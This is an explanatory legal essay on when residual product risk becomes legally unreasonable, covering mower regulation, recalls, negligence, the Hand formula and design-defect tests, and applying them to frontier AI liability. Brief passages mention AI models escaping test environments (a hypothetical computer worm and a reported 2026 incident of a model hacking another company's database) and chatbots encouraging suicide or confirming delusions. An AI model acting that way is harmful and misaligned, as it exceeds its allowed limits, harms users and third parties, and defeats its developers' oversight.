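# What Makes a Residual AI Risk Legally Unreasonable

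## What residual risk is and when the law judges it

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a product's maker has taken precautions. Almost every useful product carries some. Courts and regulators have to decide when the remaining risk is more than the law allows, and lawyers call such a risk unreasonable.

A walk-behind lawn mower cannot be made completely safe, because a blade that cuts grass will also cut fingers and toes. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US agency responsible for household products, issued a safety rule for these mowers in 1979. The agency estimated that their blades caused about 77,000 injuries a year, including some 9,900 amputated fingers and toes, according to findings reprinted with the rule in *Safety Standard for Walk-Behind Power Lawn Mowers* (2012). The rule requires foot shields, a warning label and a blade that stops within three seconds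 after the user lets go of the handle control. The agency expected these measures to prevent about 60,000 of the yearly injuries or make them less severe, leaving roughly 17,000 unaffected.

Engineers use the term in much the same way. IEC's *residual risk* (2013), a dictionary entry from the International Electrotechnical Commission, distinguishes the risk that remains after the designer's measures from the risk that remains after the user has also taken precautions. The difference matters in court because users often don't take those precautions. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for people who draft safety standards, therefore asks them to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. It aims for "tolerable risk" and accepts that some risk will remain.

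The law can judge residual risk at three stages: before the product goes on sale, while people are using it, and after it has hurt someone. The decision-maker, the evidence and the burden of proof change from one stage to the next.

### Before sale

Before sale, the usual decision-maker is a regulator writing a rule for a whole class of products. For its mower rule, the CPSC relied on injury counts, cost estimates and experiments. Its medical office timed five people as they let go of a mower handle and reached for the blade. They took 2.81 seconds on average when moving casually and 1.79 seconds when hurrying, so a three-second limit on stopping the blade leaves a hurried user exposed to a moving blade. A faster brake would have cost more. The agency estimated that the blade-stop requirements would cost $167 million a year and save $165 million in injury costs, excluding pain and suffering.

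A consumer advocate wanted a limit of two seconds or less, and the manufacturers argued that three seconds was too demanding. Writing for a federal appeals court in *Southland Mower Company v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, Gee (1980) rejected both complaints. The court held that the agency could consider the cost of faster brakes and that its rule did not have to protect every consumer.

The court was stricter about whether a risk existed in the first place. The agency must prove that a risk is real rather than speculative. The CPSC had also required a foot-shield test at the discharge chute, where the cut grass comes out. Its evidence was one operator injury in a non-random sample of 36 foot injuries, and the court struck down the requirement. The amount of proof needed depends on the harm. A remote chance of an extremely severe injury can be unreasonable if a rule would reduce it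 cheaply, while a less severe injury has to be more likely.

This kind of rule binds every manufacturer. Mower manufacturers, for example, test their own machines, or samples from each production lot, and certify that the mowers comply. Some products face stricter rules, such as new drugs in the United States, which need individual approval. The company must show that the drug merits approval before the first sale.

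### During use

Once a product is in people's hands, the question is whether something about it calls for a recall, meaning a repair, replacement, refund or withdrawal, and the evidence comes from how it performs in use. CPSC's *Stanley Black & Decker Recalls DeWALT Battery Walk-Behind Mowers* (2024) covered about 46,200 machines that could keep running after the user released the handle if water had got into it. The company had ten reports of mowers failing to shut off and one of a mower that started without its key and cut someone's finger, or about one report for every 4,200 mowers. The remedy was a free repair.

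A manufacturer can agree to a recall without anyone proving a defect in court, but if it resists, the government has to make the case. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, which covers vehicles, the Secretary of Transportation first reaches an initial decision through testing, inspection, investigation or research, and notifies the manufacturer. The Secretary may make that decision final only after the manufacturer has had a chance to argue that there is no defect or that the defect does not affect safety, according to the statute's text on FindLaw. The Secretary then orders the manufacturer to notify owners and remedy the defect, and the manufacturer can challenge the order in a federal district court. Manufacturers also have a duty of their own, which begins when they learn of a defect and decide in good faith that it is related to safety.

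A recall covers products already sold, which a new rule often does not. It also tends to concern a specific fault, as with the DeWALT mowers, rather than a danger inherent in the product, such as a mower's sharp blades.

### After harm

The third moment is the lawsuit. In October 2018, Jerome McDonnell was mowing straight down a slope in his Pennsylvania backyard when he slipped on wet grass and his left foot slid under the mower. He spent 88 days in hospital and had 25 operations. He had glanced at the pictures on the mower's labels, which told users to mow across slopes and never up and down.

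At trial, his expert argued that the mower was defective because a longer rear deck, a design patented in the 1960s, would have kept his foot away from the blade. The manufacturer's expert recreated the fall on a tilting table and testified that a person who slips on a steep slope clings to the handle and lifts the back wheels, so the injury could have happened with the longer deck too. After about two hours, the jury found no unreasonably dangerous defect in the design. An appeals court upheld the verdict in August 2026 in *McDonnell v. MTD Products, Inc.* (Bowes, 2026).

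A jury usually decides these cases, based on evidence about one accident and whatever the experts can reconstruct. The injured person must show that the claim is more likely true than not. If the claim succeeds, the manufacturer pays damages but is not ordered to redesign anything, although the prospect of more lawsuits may persuade it to. Another jury, hearing about another accident, can reach a different answer on the same mower model.

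Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, as Open Casebook's *Strict Liability and Product Liability* explains, the defendant must pay even if it neither meant harm nor fell below the community's standard of care. In strict product liability cases, the plaintiff must still prove that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the harm, so the maker does not pay for every injury.

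A product can have three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in a particular unit, such as a badly welded handle. A design defect is a flaw in the plan, so every unit has it. The third kind is a missing or inadequate warning.

Another Pennsylvania mower case illustrates the difference between negligence and strict liability. A grandmother reversed a riding mower over her seven-year-old grandson, who had slipped behind it, and surgeons amputated his leg below the knee. The blades on that model kept turning in reverse. The family sued on both theories. Bowes (2025) explained in *L.T. v. Kubota Manufacturing of America Corporation* that the strict liability claims concern the product's condition, while the negligence claim concerns the company's conduct. The family's expert had tested the tractor and found that with a blade cut-off it would have rolled back at most 13 inches, less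 than half the distance to the blades. The company's expert said the blades would have kept turning for several feet. The trial judge believed the company's expert and dismissed the case. The appeals court sent it back because the jury should have decided which expert to believe.

### Three questions inside one word

Whether a risk is "unreasonable" can depend on whether the maker was careless, whether the design is too dangerous, or whether anyone should be carrying on the activity at all. These are separate tests, and a product can pass one and fail another.

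Negligence law concerns carelessness. A court weighs what harm the maker could have foreseen, and how bad it might be, against what a precaution would have cost. American judges sometimes express this balance as the Hand formula. A company can be careful and still produce a dangerous design if nobody could have known of the danger, or be careless and produce a safe one by luck.

In theory, whether a design is too dangerous is a separate question from negligence, since the jury judges the machine rather than the people who built it. But many courts decide it by weighing the design's risks against its usefulness, which involves most of the same factors as negligence. Cupp and Polage, in the *New York University Law Review*, described the result as strict liability that is essentially subject to a negligence analysis, and noted that commentators had begun to wonder whether a plaintiff's choice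 between the two labels was mostly rhetorical. The choice can still change what evidence a jury hears. In Pennsylvania, a maker may not defend a design against a strict liability claim by showing that it met government standards, but the same evidence is generally admissible in a negligence claim.

Regulators weigh risk against usefulness too, and they disagree about how much the buyer's own choice should count. The Consumer Product Safety Act does not define "unreasonable risk". When the CPSC proposed in 2017 to require flesh-detecting brakes on table saws, Commissioner Mohorovic dissented. He argued in *Statement of Commissioner Joseph P. Mohorovic on the Commission's Proposed Mandatory Rule* (2017) that buyers understood the danger of a spinning blade and that most had declined to pay for the safer saw. On that view, a serious risk can be reasonable. The argument is strongest for an adult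 who buys a saw and uses it alone, and much weaker for a child standing behind a tractor, who neither bought the machine nor accepted its risk.

Regulators and courts rarely consider whether an activity involving ordinary goods should happen at all. The CPSC did so briefly for mowers, and found that the public had a substantial need for them and that nothing could completely replace them. Courts come closer to the question when they decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, as storing explosives in a populated area is. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) lists the factors: how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is to society and how common it is. An activity that qualifies remains legal, but whoever carries it on is liable for the harm it causes, however careful they were. An outright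 ban generally has to come from a legislature or a regulator.

### Standards and thresholds

Lawyers also distinguish a standard from a threshold. A standard is a general instruction, such as "take reasonable care", that a judge or jury applies to the facts after the event, while a threshold is a line fixed in advance. Despite its name, the CPSC's "safety standard" for mowers is mostly a set of thresholds. For example, a blade that stops in 2.9 seconds complies, but one that takes 3.1 seconds does not.

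A threshold is easy to enforce. According to CPSC's *Yazoo Mfg Co Initiates Safety Modification Program for Walk-Behind Lawn Mowers*, the company agreed to modify commercial mowers that consumers had bought, because the machines had no control to stop the blade within three seconds. Nobody needed to argue about whether the design was reasonable. A threshold also helps the manufacturer, which can test a mower before selling it and know whether it complies.

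The weakness is that somebody has to choose the number, and the number is usually a proxy for risk. The three-second limit specifies how quickly a mower blade must stop, but the CPSC never declared how many amputations a year would be acceptable. An acceptable-risk threshold in the full sense would fix a level of risk above which a company may not release a product or keep it in use. Such thresholds are much harder to write. When the mower manufacturers argued that a slowing blade does less damage, the court in *Southland* replied that no available test could determine the speed at which the risk became reasonable.

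A standard avoids this problem because courts apply it after the fact. The jury in the McDonnell case could consider the slope, the wet grass and the proposed deck together, which no rule-writer in 1979 could have done. But somebody has to get hurt first, and the maker learns what was required of it only years later. Meeting a threshold also does not always settle whether a design is reasonable. The trial court in McDonnell excluded evidence that the mower complied with government regulations, so the jury judged the design without it.

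### Why the question now reaches AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Developers can test a model for dangerous abilities and add safeguards against misuse, but as with the mower, some risk remains when the product is released.

These companies can face liability even without an AI statute. As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, everyone already owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. In one of their hypothetical cases, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it plausible that existing law would already make the company liable for failing to take due care. What reasonable care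 requires of a frontier developer is still unclear. There is little case law on general-purpose models, and courts have not settled whether software counts as a "product".

Waiting for lawsuits to decide which risks are unreasonable is also riskier for AI than it was for mowers. A company can pay damages only up to what it owns, so the threat of a judgment gives it no extra reason to avoid a harm larger than that. van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that rules set in advance should be the main safeguard, with lawsuits in support. But the CPSC had injury counts and stopwatch studies before it chose three seconds, while a new AI model has no injury record before its release. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), a commentary on proposed state laws, also found no consensus on what "unreasonable risk" should mean for AI or on which institutions should define it.

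## How negligence law weighs precautions against harm

Negligence applies more widely than any other test for unreasonable risk because everyone owes a duty of reasonable care. Its best-known formula comes from a case about a barge that sank in New York Harbor during the Second World War.

### The barge and the formula

On January 4, 1944, the *Anna C*, carrying flour for the US government, lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied outside it. A tug arrived to move a barge from the next pier. A deckhand and a harbormaster from the tug adjusted the *Anna C*'s mooring lines badly, and soon all six barges drifted away. The *Anna C* hit a tanker, and the tanker's propeller made a hole near the bottom of the barge's hull. Two tugs with pumps came to help and could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, the man employed to look after it, had gone ashore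 at five o'clock the previous afternoon and was still away twenty-one hours later.

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the Second Circuit had to decide whether the owner of a barge that broke away shared the blame. Judge Learned Hand reviewed a century of decisions about barges left without an attendant and found no general rule. He proposed that an owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who leaves out a precaution is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L.

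Hand put no figures into the formula. He pointed out that an accident was more likely because the January days were short, wartime traffic was heavy and crews were constantly moving barges in and out. Against this, he noted that a bargee who lives aboard "must go ashore at times". He concluded only that the owner should have had someone on board during daylight working hours, unless the absence was excused, and he left open the rule for nights. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking but could recover in full for the propeller damage, since a bargee could not have prevented the collision.

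### One precaution at a time

The formula works best when a court applies it to each additional precaution separately. Suppose a company's machines injure 30 people a year, at an average cost of $300,000 per injury. A guard costing $4 million a year would reduce the injuries to 10. It would prevent $6 million of harm, so negligence law requires it. A second guard, also costing $4 million a year, would reduce the injuries from 10 to 4. That would prevent only $1.8 million of harm, so the company may leave it off, and the remaining 10 injuries a year are a reasonable residual risk.

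A company that considered the guards only as a package could justify fitting neither, because the pair costs $8 million and prevents $7.8 million of harm. Each year, 20 people would then suffer injuries that the first guard would have prevented at a reasonable cost.

The answer also depends on the value the court puts on an injury. If the court values each injury at $700,000, the second guard would prevent $4.2 million of harm and the law would require it. The CPSC's mower rule was similarly close, because its blade-stop requirements cost slightly more than they saved until the agency counted pain and suffering.

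Under negligence law, the ten people who are still injured receive nothing from the company. Under strict liability, the company would owe them $3 million, but it would still leave off the second guard, because the guard would cost $4 million and reduce its damages by only $1.8 million. On these figures, the choice of rule affects who pays for the remaining injuries but not how the company builds the machine.

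### What the maker could have foreseen

P and L describe the danger as a careful person would have seen it beforehand, whatever the defendant thought. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case from 1837, neighbors repeatedly warned a man that his haystack might catch fire. He thought it was safe, but it burned, and the court held him liable for the damage to nearby buildings. Foreseeable dangers can also include other people's carelessness. In *Carroll Towing*, the barge owner should have expected that harbor crews working in a hurry would sometimes tie bad knots.

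A foreseeable danger is not necessarily unreasonable. Fathom, an AI governance organization, gives the example of driving at night, which is always somewhat risky but not negligent in itself. Driving far above the speed limit on a winding residential road at night could be negligent.

Foreseeability also affects whether a maker is liable for what other people do with its product. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts now tend to excuse a defendant when a third party's misuse was unforeseeable. AI companies would find it hard to call many kinds of misuse unforeseeable, because they have publicly warned of them. But judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because liability would seem unfair, and some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over plainly foreseeable misuse.

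### Custom and technical standards

Following industry practice is not a complete defense against a charge of carelessness, though companies often offer it as one. Hand (1932) explained why in *The Tj Hooper*. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale came up off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. Four other tows had already sheltered in the Delaware Breakwater after the morning forecast. The evening forecast, broadcast by radio, was worse, but neither tug received it because the tugs' owner had not supplied radios and the masters' own sets were not working.

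Hand held the tugs' owner liable even though only one towing company equipped its tugs with radios at the time. A suitable set was cheap and fairly reliable, and it could receive warnings that a tug pulling heavy barges had no other way to get. Hand wrote that careful practice and common practice are usually the same, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that courts must have the last word. The ruling was narrower than that passage. Hand found no settled custom about radios, since some tugs had them and others did not, so he did not have to condemn a universal practice.

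Courts treat written technical standards similarly. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, reviewed 107 reported cases and found that complying with a standard almost never decided a case in the defendant's favor, and that failing to comply was rarely enough on its own to lose one. They found the cases through keyword searches and used ChatGPT to help find patterns and draft the analysis, so the study is a better guide to the arguments lawyers make than to how often those arguments succeed.

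A standard usually reaches the jury through an expert witness. One side's engineer might cite it to show that the industry knew of a danger or that a safer method was feasible. The judge first decides whether the expert's method is reliable and whether the standard would help the jurors or mislead them into treating it as law. The judge also considers whether the standard covers this defendant and this risk, and whether it existed when the defendant acted. In a trial over a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, for example, Tesla wanted to use an industry document that classifies levels of driving automation to show that its system required a driver's full attention. The plaintiffs tried to keep the document out, but the judge allowed it. The jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million.

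Breaking a legal requirement is more serious than departing from an industry code. In a 2022 Michigan case that Hurwitz and Lu describe, the court treated the electrical industry's safety code only as evidence of what care required. But the power company had also breached a federal permit, and the court counted that breach toward negligence *per se*, a doctrine under which breaking a safety law can itself establish a lack of care.

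The US standards agency, NIST, has published a risk management framework for AI, and ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems. These standards have appeared unusually early, before the industry has a long record of accidents or settled engineering practice. Hurwitz and Lu therefore expect courts to treat them as evidence, not as a safe harbor. A developer that followed one could show it had a process for managing risk, but a jury could still find that it released a dangerous model.

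### What jurors are told

Hand wrote that algebra might "possibly" make the idea clearer, and jurors may never hear of his formula. California's standard jury instruction on negligence, which Ramakrishnan quotes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), contains no formula and tells jurors to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the same situation. Judges discuss the same factors as Hand, but usually without multiplying anything. The formula is more useful to a lawyer building an argument or a judge explaining a ruling than to a jury.

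That may suit defendants, because the arithmetic can look callous. It allows a company to let people get hurt when preventing their injuries would cost too much, and critics often cite the Ford Pinto as an example. *Just Strict Liability*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, makes the related argument that a lenient negligence rule works as an economic subsidy when decision-makers apply it to activities they favor. In the example of the two guards, the injured people provide a subsidy of $3 million a year.

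One reply is that a burden is not always a loss of profit. In *Carroll Towing*, part of the burden was a man's loss of freedom to leave his boat. Excessive caution can also cause deaths. Ramakrishnan gives the example of vaccines, some of which liability has probably driven off the market or made scarcer. This reply is a good answer to the claim that companies should take every possible precaution, but a weaker reason for making the ten injured people bear their own losses, since the company could compensate them without fitting the second guard. To defend negligence on that point, its supporters must show that making companies pay for reasonable risks would itself do damage.

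### The case for negligence in AI

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, tries to show this for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents. Most scholars who write about AI liability want to replace negligence, often with strict liability. His main objection to strict liability is that a developer bears all its costs but receives only part of the benefit its model brings to society. Suppose people ask a chatbot about safe doses of a common medicine, and its developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer to harm themselves. The developer will probably make the chatbot refuse too often, even though most people who ask have good reasons. Under negligence, the developer pays only if its decision to provide the information was unjustified.

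Supporters of strict liability, including the law professor Gabriel Weil, reply that the government could subsidize socially valuable AI. Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy would not help with the chatbot, because the developer would still save money by blocking that particular answer. A subsidy precise enough to change the developer's decision would be very hard to administer.

Negligence also covers harm that occurs without a sale. Product liability generally depends on commercial distribution, so it might not cover a model that thieves steal because of poor security, or one that causes damage while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, for example, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked into another company's database.

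Weil also objects that some residual risk may come from dangerous behavior that developers cannot predict or prevent with current science. If no precaution would have worked, he argues, a court cannot say that the developer should have taken one, and the victim loses. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be negligent. He cites a 2014 decision in which Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 British case about a cricket ball hit out of the ground, Lord Reid wrote that if cricket could not be played somewhere without creating a substantial risk, it should not be played there at all.

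In Hand's terms, not releasing a product is also a precaution, and its burden is whatever people lose by going without the product. Under the formula, then, releasing a product at all can be negligent. But courts sometimes decline to rule that merely carrying on an activity is negligent, and they have not yet had to decide the point for a frontier model. The AI developers Ramakrishnan looked at said in their defense that they had taken reasonable precautions. He found none that claimed its model's behavior was impossible to predict or prevent.

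### Proving carelessness when a model misbehaves

Even if the law favors a victim, proving carelessness can be expensive. Few people outside the leading AI companies understand how those companies train and test their models, and many who do are former employees or depend on the companies for access. A victim's family might therefore struggle to find an expert willing to testify.

Ramakrishnan's solution is a malfunction doctrine. If a model encourages a user to commit suicide, or confirms a psychotic user's delusion that a relative is plotting murder, the victim's side could reach the jury by proving what the model did, without separate evidence of what the developer did wrong. The victim's side would still have to prove that the model's behavior caused the harm, and the developer could still argue to the jury that it had been careful. A stronger version would make the developer prove that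 it had taken reasonable care.

The idea extends an old rule called *res ipsa loquitur*, which lets a jury infer negligence from the kind of accident that does not usually happen without it. Ramakrishnan suggests recognizing a malfunction when the model's behavior would count as a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, or when it violates a clear expectation of safety.

The proposal works best for obvious failures. A chatbot that suggests a plausible but mistaken diagnosis has not clearly malfunctioned, so the patient would still need evidence of carelessness. The proposal also does little for the victims of a hacker who learned to code from a model that taught well and followed its instructions. Both cases would still depend on the ordinary balancing of risks and precautions, where the facts are hardest to establish.

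LawAI, a legal research organization, sees an advantage in deciding such questions after the event, because governments then do not have to agree in advance on how much AI risk is acceptable. Fathom is less confident, and imagines a juror trying to decide whether a company chose the right safety tests ten years earlier, in a field that has since changed beyond recognition.

Liability may also discourage developers from looking for dangers. A company can use its test results to show that it was careful, but a plaintiff may use the same results to help prove that the company knew of the risk, and that knowledge can lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious flaw because governments and the public depend on these companies to discover what their models can do.

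### Harms too large to pay for

Maritime law let the tug's owner in *Carroll Towing* limit how much it had to pay, and the Second Circuit recognized that the money might not cover every claim. Most companies can pay only as much as their assets are worth. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability when a company can't pay for all the harm it might cause, and gives the example of a developer that has $5 billion in assets, could cause a $200 billion catastrophe, and can choose one of three safety programs. The last two columns below show the chance of catastrophe multiplied first by the total harm and then by the most the developer could lose.

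| Safety program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Developer's expected loss if liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Under Hand's formula, a developer should choose the comprehensive program because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected harm. But under strict liability, a developer that cared only about money would stop at the basic program, because upgrading to the advanced one would cost $40 million more and reduce its own expected loss by only $25 million.

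Negligence law gives the developer another reason to upgrade, because it pays nothing if a jury finds that it took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan says this creates a significant incentive to choose either of the better programs, but his figures only partly support that. If the advanced program satisfied a jury, the developer would spend an extra $40 million to avoid an expected loss of $50 million, which is worthwhile. But a court that followed Hand's formula would demand the comprehensive program, which costs $190 million more than the basic one and still saves the developer no more than $50 million. A purely self-interested company would do better to risk bankruptcy. These figures also depend on everyone knowing the probabilities, which they do not for a real frontier model.

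Executives may care about more than expected losses, including their reputations and their own shares in the company. But the threat of ruin can also make them more reckless. A developer that has already caused a disaster, and is waiting for a judgment it cannot pay, might rush out a more powerful model in the hope of earning enough to survive. It would have little left to lose if that model caused a second disaster.

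Weil's answer, in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), is to let people sue over smaller disasters that came close to being catastrophic. The company would still be able to pay and would have a reason to act on the warning, but this depends on a smaller disaster coming first. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider making directors and officers personally liable for some catastrophes, for instance if their company left out a safety measure that a comparable developer used and that would probably have prevented the harm. Like the tug owners who went without radios, they could not excuse themselves by showing that others had also gone without the precaution. Personal liability would get executives' attention, although their combined fortunes would rarely cover a loss of $200 billion.

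Ramakrishnan does not think any of these changes would be enough. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, and that detailed safety rules might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now says those capabilities are emerging, and that government officials or independent experts need legal authority to check developers' precautions before anyone is hurt.

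## How courts decide that a design is defective

A court can identify a manufacturing defect by comparing the faulty unit with the maker's plans or with other units. It cannot identify a design defect this way, so it needs another standard. American courts have asked whether a product was as safe as buyers expected, whether its risks outweighed its benefits, and whether the maker could have used a safer design.

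### "Unreasonably dangerous"

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes summaries of American law called Restatements. They do not bind courts, but many courts adopt them. Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1965, made sellers strictly liable for defective products that were "unreasonably dangerous" to the user. A comment on the section defined such a product as one more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect, given what people generally know about it. The drafters wanted to protect sellers of products with well-known health risks, such as butter, sugar and liquor.

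Under this consumer-expectations test, a maker could escape liability because the danger was obvious. The Supreme Court of California rejected that result in 1972, holding that a jury could find a power mower defective even though any buyer could have seen its unguarded hole. In many other cases, buyers have no clear expectations. John Wade, a law school dean, pointed out that a consumer often has no idea how safe a product could be.

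On the same day as the mower decision, the court ruled in a bread truck driver's case and dropped the words "unreasonably dangerous" from California's test. In a crash, a weak metal catch had broken, and the sliding bread trays threw the driver through the windshield. The court worried that the phrase would make injured people prove both that a product had a defect and that the defect was unreasonably dangerous. But dropping it left trial judges with no agreed definition of a design defect to give to juries.

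### Who has to prove it

The court defined a design defect in a case about an accident at a Santa Cruz construction site in August 1970. Ray Barker was filling in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader, a machine he had driven only a few times. As he raised lumber on a steep slope, his coworkers thought the load was tipping and shouted at him to jump. He did, and a piece of falling lumber hit him.

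Barker's expert testified that the loader needed a roll bar, seat belts and outriggers, which are mechanical arms that brace a machine against the ground. The maker's experts replied that outriggers would turn the loader into a crane, that the machine was too bulky to roll over completely, and that seat belts could trap an operator in an emergency. The judge told the jurors that a design was defective if it was unreasonably dangerous for its intended use. They decided for the maker by ten votes to two.

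In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), the Supreme Court of California reversed that judgment and gave injured people two ways to prove a design defect. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a reasonably foreseeable use. Or they can show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury can consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and disadvantages would have been.

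Shifting the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose jurors cannot decide whether seat belts would save more loader operators than they would trap. Normally the injured person would lose, but under *Barker* the maker loses. The court reasoned that the maker knows far more than its customers about the cost and feasibility of other designs.

An association of trial lawyers objected that weighing risks against benefits would bring negligence back into strict liability. The court replied that juries often can't avoid this weighing. Moving a car's fuel tank might prevent one kind of explosion but make more common accidents worse, and a jury has to consider both. The court also said jurors should judge the design with hindsight, so a maker could lose even if it had acted reasonably when it designed the product.

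Courts have disagreed about how far to judge a product by dangers discovered after its sale. In 1982 the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that asbestos manufacturers could be liable even for a danger that nobody could have known about at the time of sale. An outline published by the New Jersey Courts notes that people thought this went too far, and the state has since retreated from it. According to New Jersey Courts' *Design Defect* (1999), a set of model jury instructions, a maker is not at fault for an unknowable danger but must prove that the danger was unknowable.

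### What ordinary users know

The consumer-expectations test appeals to plaintiffs because they may not need an expert. The Supreme Court of California limited it in *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994). Terri Soule's Camaro had collided with a skidding Datsun, and the Camaro's left front wheel broke loose and struck the underside of the floor. Soule argued that this drove the floor up into her feet and broke her ankles. She blamed a bad weld and a frame that did not stop the wheel from moving backward. Her experts pointed out that the Ford Mustang's frame gave better protection. General Motors argued that the force of the crash would have broken her ankles anyway, but the jury awarded her $1.65 million.

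The court held that the jury should not have received an instruction on consumer expectations, because ordinary drivers do not know how a wheel bracket should perform in an angled collision at a disputed speed. The consumer expectations test applies only when users know from everyday experience what minimum safety to expect. In an earlier case, a bus passenger who was thrown from her seat during a sharp turn needed only photographs showing no grab bar within easy reach, because jurors already knew what riding a bus was like.

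When the consumer expectations test applies, the maker cannot defend the design with expert evidence about its risks and benefits. Nor can the plaintiff call an expert to say what ordinary consumers expect if jurors already know. Soule kept her award even though the jury was wrongly instructed on this test, because both sides had argued the case through experts and the error had probably made no difference.

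General Motors wanted the court to abolish the test. It argued that consumers know little about how safe complex products can be, and that jurors would concentrate on one accident without asking how a design change would affect other drivers. The court replied that some failures are obvious even to people who know nothing about engineering. In 1985, a California appeals court had described one such failure, in which a metal plate bridging the gap between a loading dock and a truck suddenly flew apart and injured a worker. A juror who had never seen such a plate could still conclude that it shouldn't fly apart.

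Courts have limited the consumer-expectations test for familiar products too, including an air bag in *Pruitt v. General Motors Corp.* (1999). The New Jersey instructions reserve the test for rare, obvious cases, such as a bicycle whose brakes fail when a rider would reasonably expect them to work.

### Comparing a design with a safer one

Most other design claims depend on the risk-utility test, under which a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Wade proposed seven factors for this test in 1973, and New Jersey's highest court adopted them:

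- How useful is the product to its user and to the public?
- How likely is it to injure someone, and how badly?
- Could a safer product meet the same need?
- Could the maker remove the danger without making the product less useful or too expensive?
- Could users avoid the danger by taking care?
- Would users know about the danger, either because it is obvious or because of a warning?
- Could the maker spread the cost of injuries through higher prices or insurance?

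Wade's factors have no assigned weights, so two juries can agree on every fact and still reach different verdicts. New Jersey judges choose the factors that fit the case and do not give jurors the last factor on the list.

The list can also lead a jury to weigh the wrong things. If jurors weighed all of a car's benefits against the injuries caused by one exposed bolt near its fuel tank, the maker would almost always win, because the benefits are so much greater. David Owen, a law professor, argued that jurors should instead decide whether the maker was right to leave out the particular safety feature that the plaintiff proposed. Negligence law similarly considers each extra machine guard separately.

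The American Law Institute took a similar approach in its Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, published in 1998. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk and leaving out that alternative made the product not reasonably safe.

An alternative design must improve safety overall. A longer rear deck might have protected Jerome McDonnell when he slipped behind his mower, but it would not qualify if it caused more injuries than it prevented. A maker is also not liable merely because someone else has a better design. According to the comments quoted in the New Jersey instructions, several designs for the same product can all be reasonably safe.

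Section 2(b) is more favorable to makers than *Barker*. The plaintiff must prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, and the jury considers only foreseeable risks. Consumer expectations can influence the balance but no longer provide a separate way to win. For a complicated product, the plaintiff will usually need an engineer to explain the alternative, which can make a small claim too expensive to bring. In 2014, Pennsylvania's highest court declined to adopt Section 2(b) and allowed plaintiffs to prove a defect using either consumer expectations or risk-utility.

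### When no safer design exists

Some dangerous products have no obvious safer version. In May 1974, Gary O'Brien, 23, arrived uninvited at a house in New Jersey and dived into an above-ground swimming pool. The pool held about three and a half feet of water and was labeled "DO NOT DIVE" on the outside in half-inch letters. His outstretched hands slid apart on the vinyl bottom, and his head hit it.

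O'Brien's expert testified that wet vinyl was more than twice as slippery as the rubber latex used in in-ground pools, but he admitted knowing of no above-ground pool lined with anything except vinyl. The maker's expert said the slippery surface could protect a diver, because it let the arms glide along the bottom before the head reached it. The trial judge would not let the jury consider whether the design was defective.

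In *O'Brien v. Muskin Corp* (1983), the Supreme Court of New Jersey ordered a new trial. It held that O'Brien did not have to prove that a safer design existed, because a jury could decide that the pool's risks outweighed its usefulness even if no safer pool was possible. The court distinguished essential products from luxuries, and said that the maker of a very dangerous luxury might have to pay for the injuries it causes or stop selling it.

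Justice Schreiber disagreed, arguing that a product with an adequate warning and no known alternative was not defectively designed, however dangerous it was. He thought the majority was making companies liable without a real defect. The majority replied that, under his rule, makers could protect themselves with a warning label no matter how many people their products killed. His rule would also have left the decision about which products to sell mainly to companies and their customers, while the majority thought courts should have a say.

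New Jersey's legislature later largely sided with Schreiber. Makers now have a defense if no practical and technically feasible alternative would have prevented the harm without substantially impairing the product's function. A narrow exception removes this defense for extremely dangerous products with little or no use, if users could not be expected to know the risks or if the product threatens other people.

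The Third Restatement also rejects the broad approach in *O'Brien*. Its comments list above-ground pools, alcohol and firearms as common products that still require proof of an ordinary defect. But it says there may be liability without an alternative design if a design is "manifestly unreasonable", meaning very dangerous and of very little social value. Its example is an exploding novelty cigar that sets fire to a man's beard.

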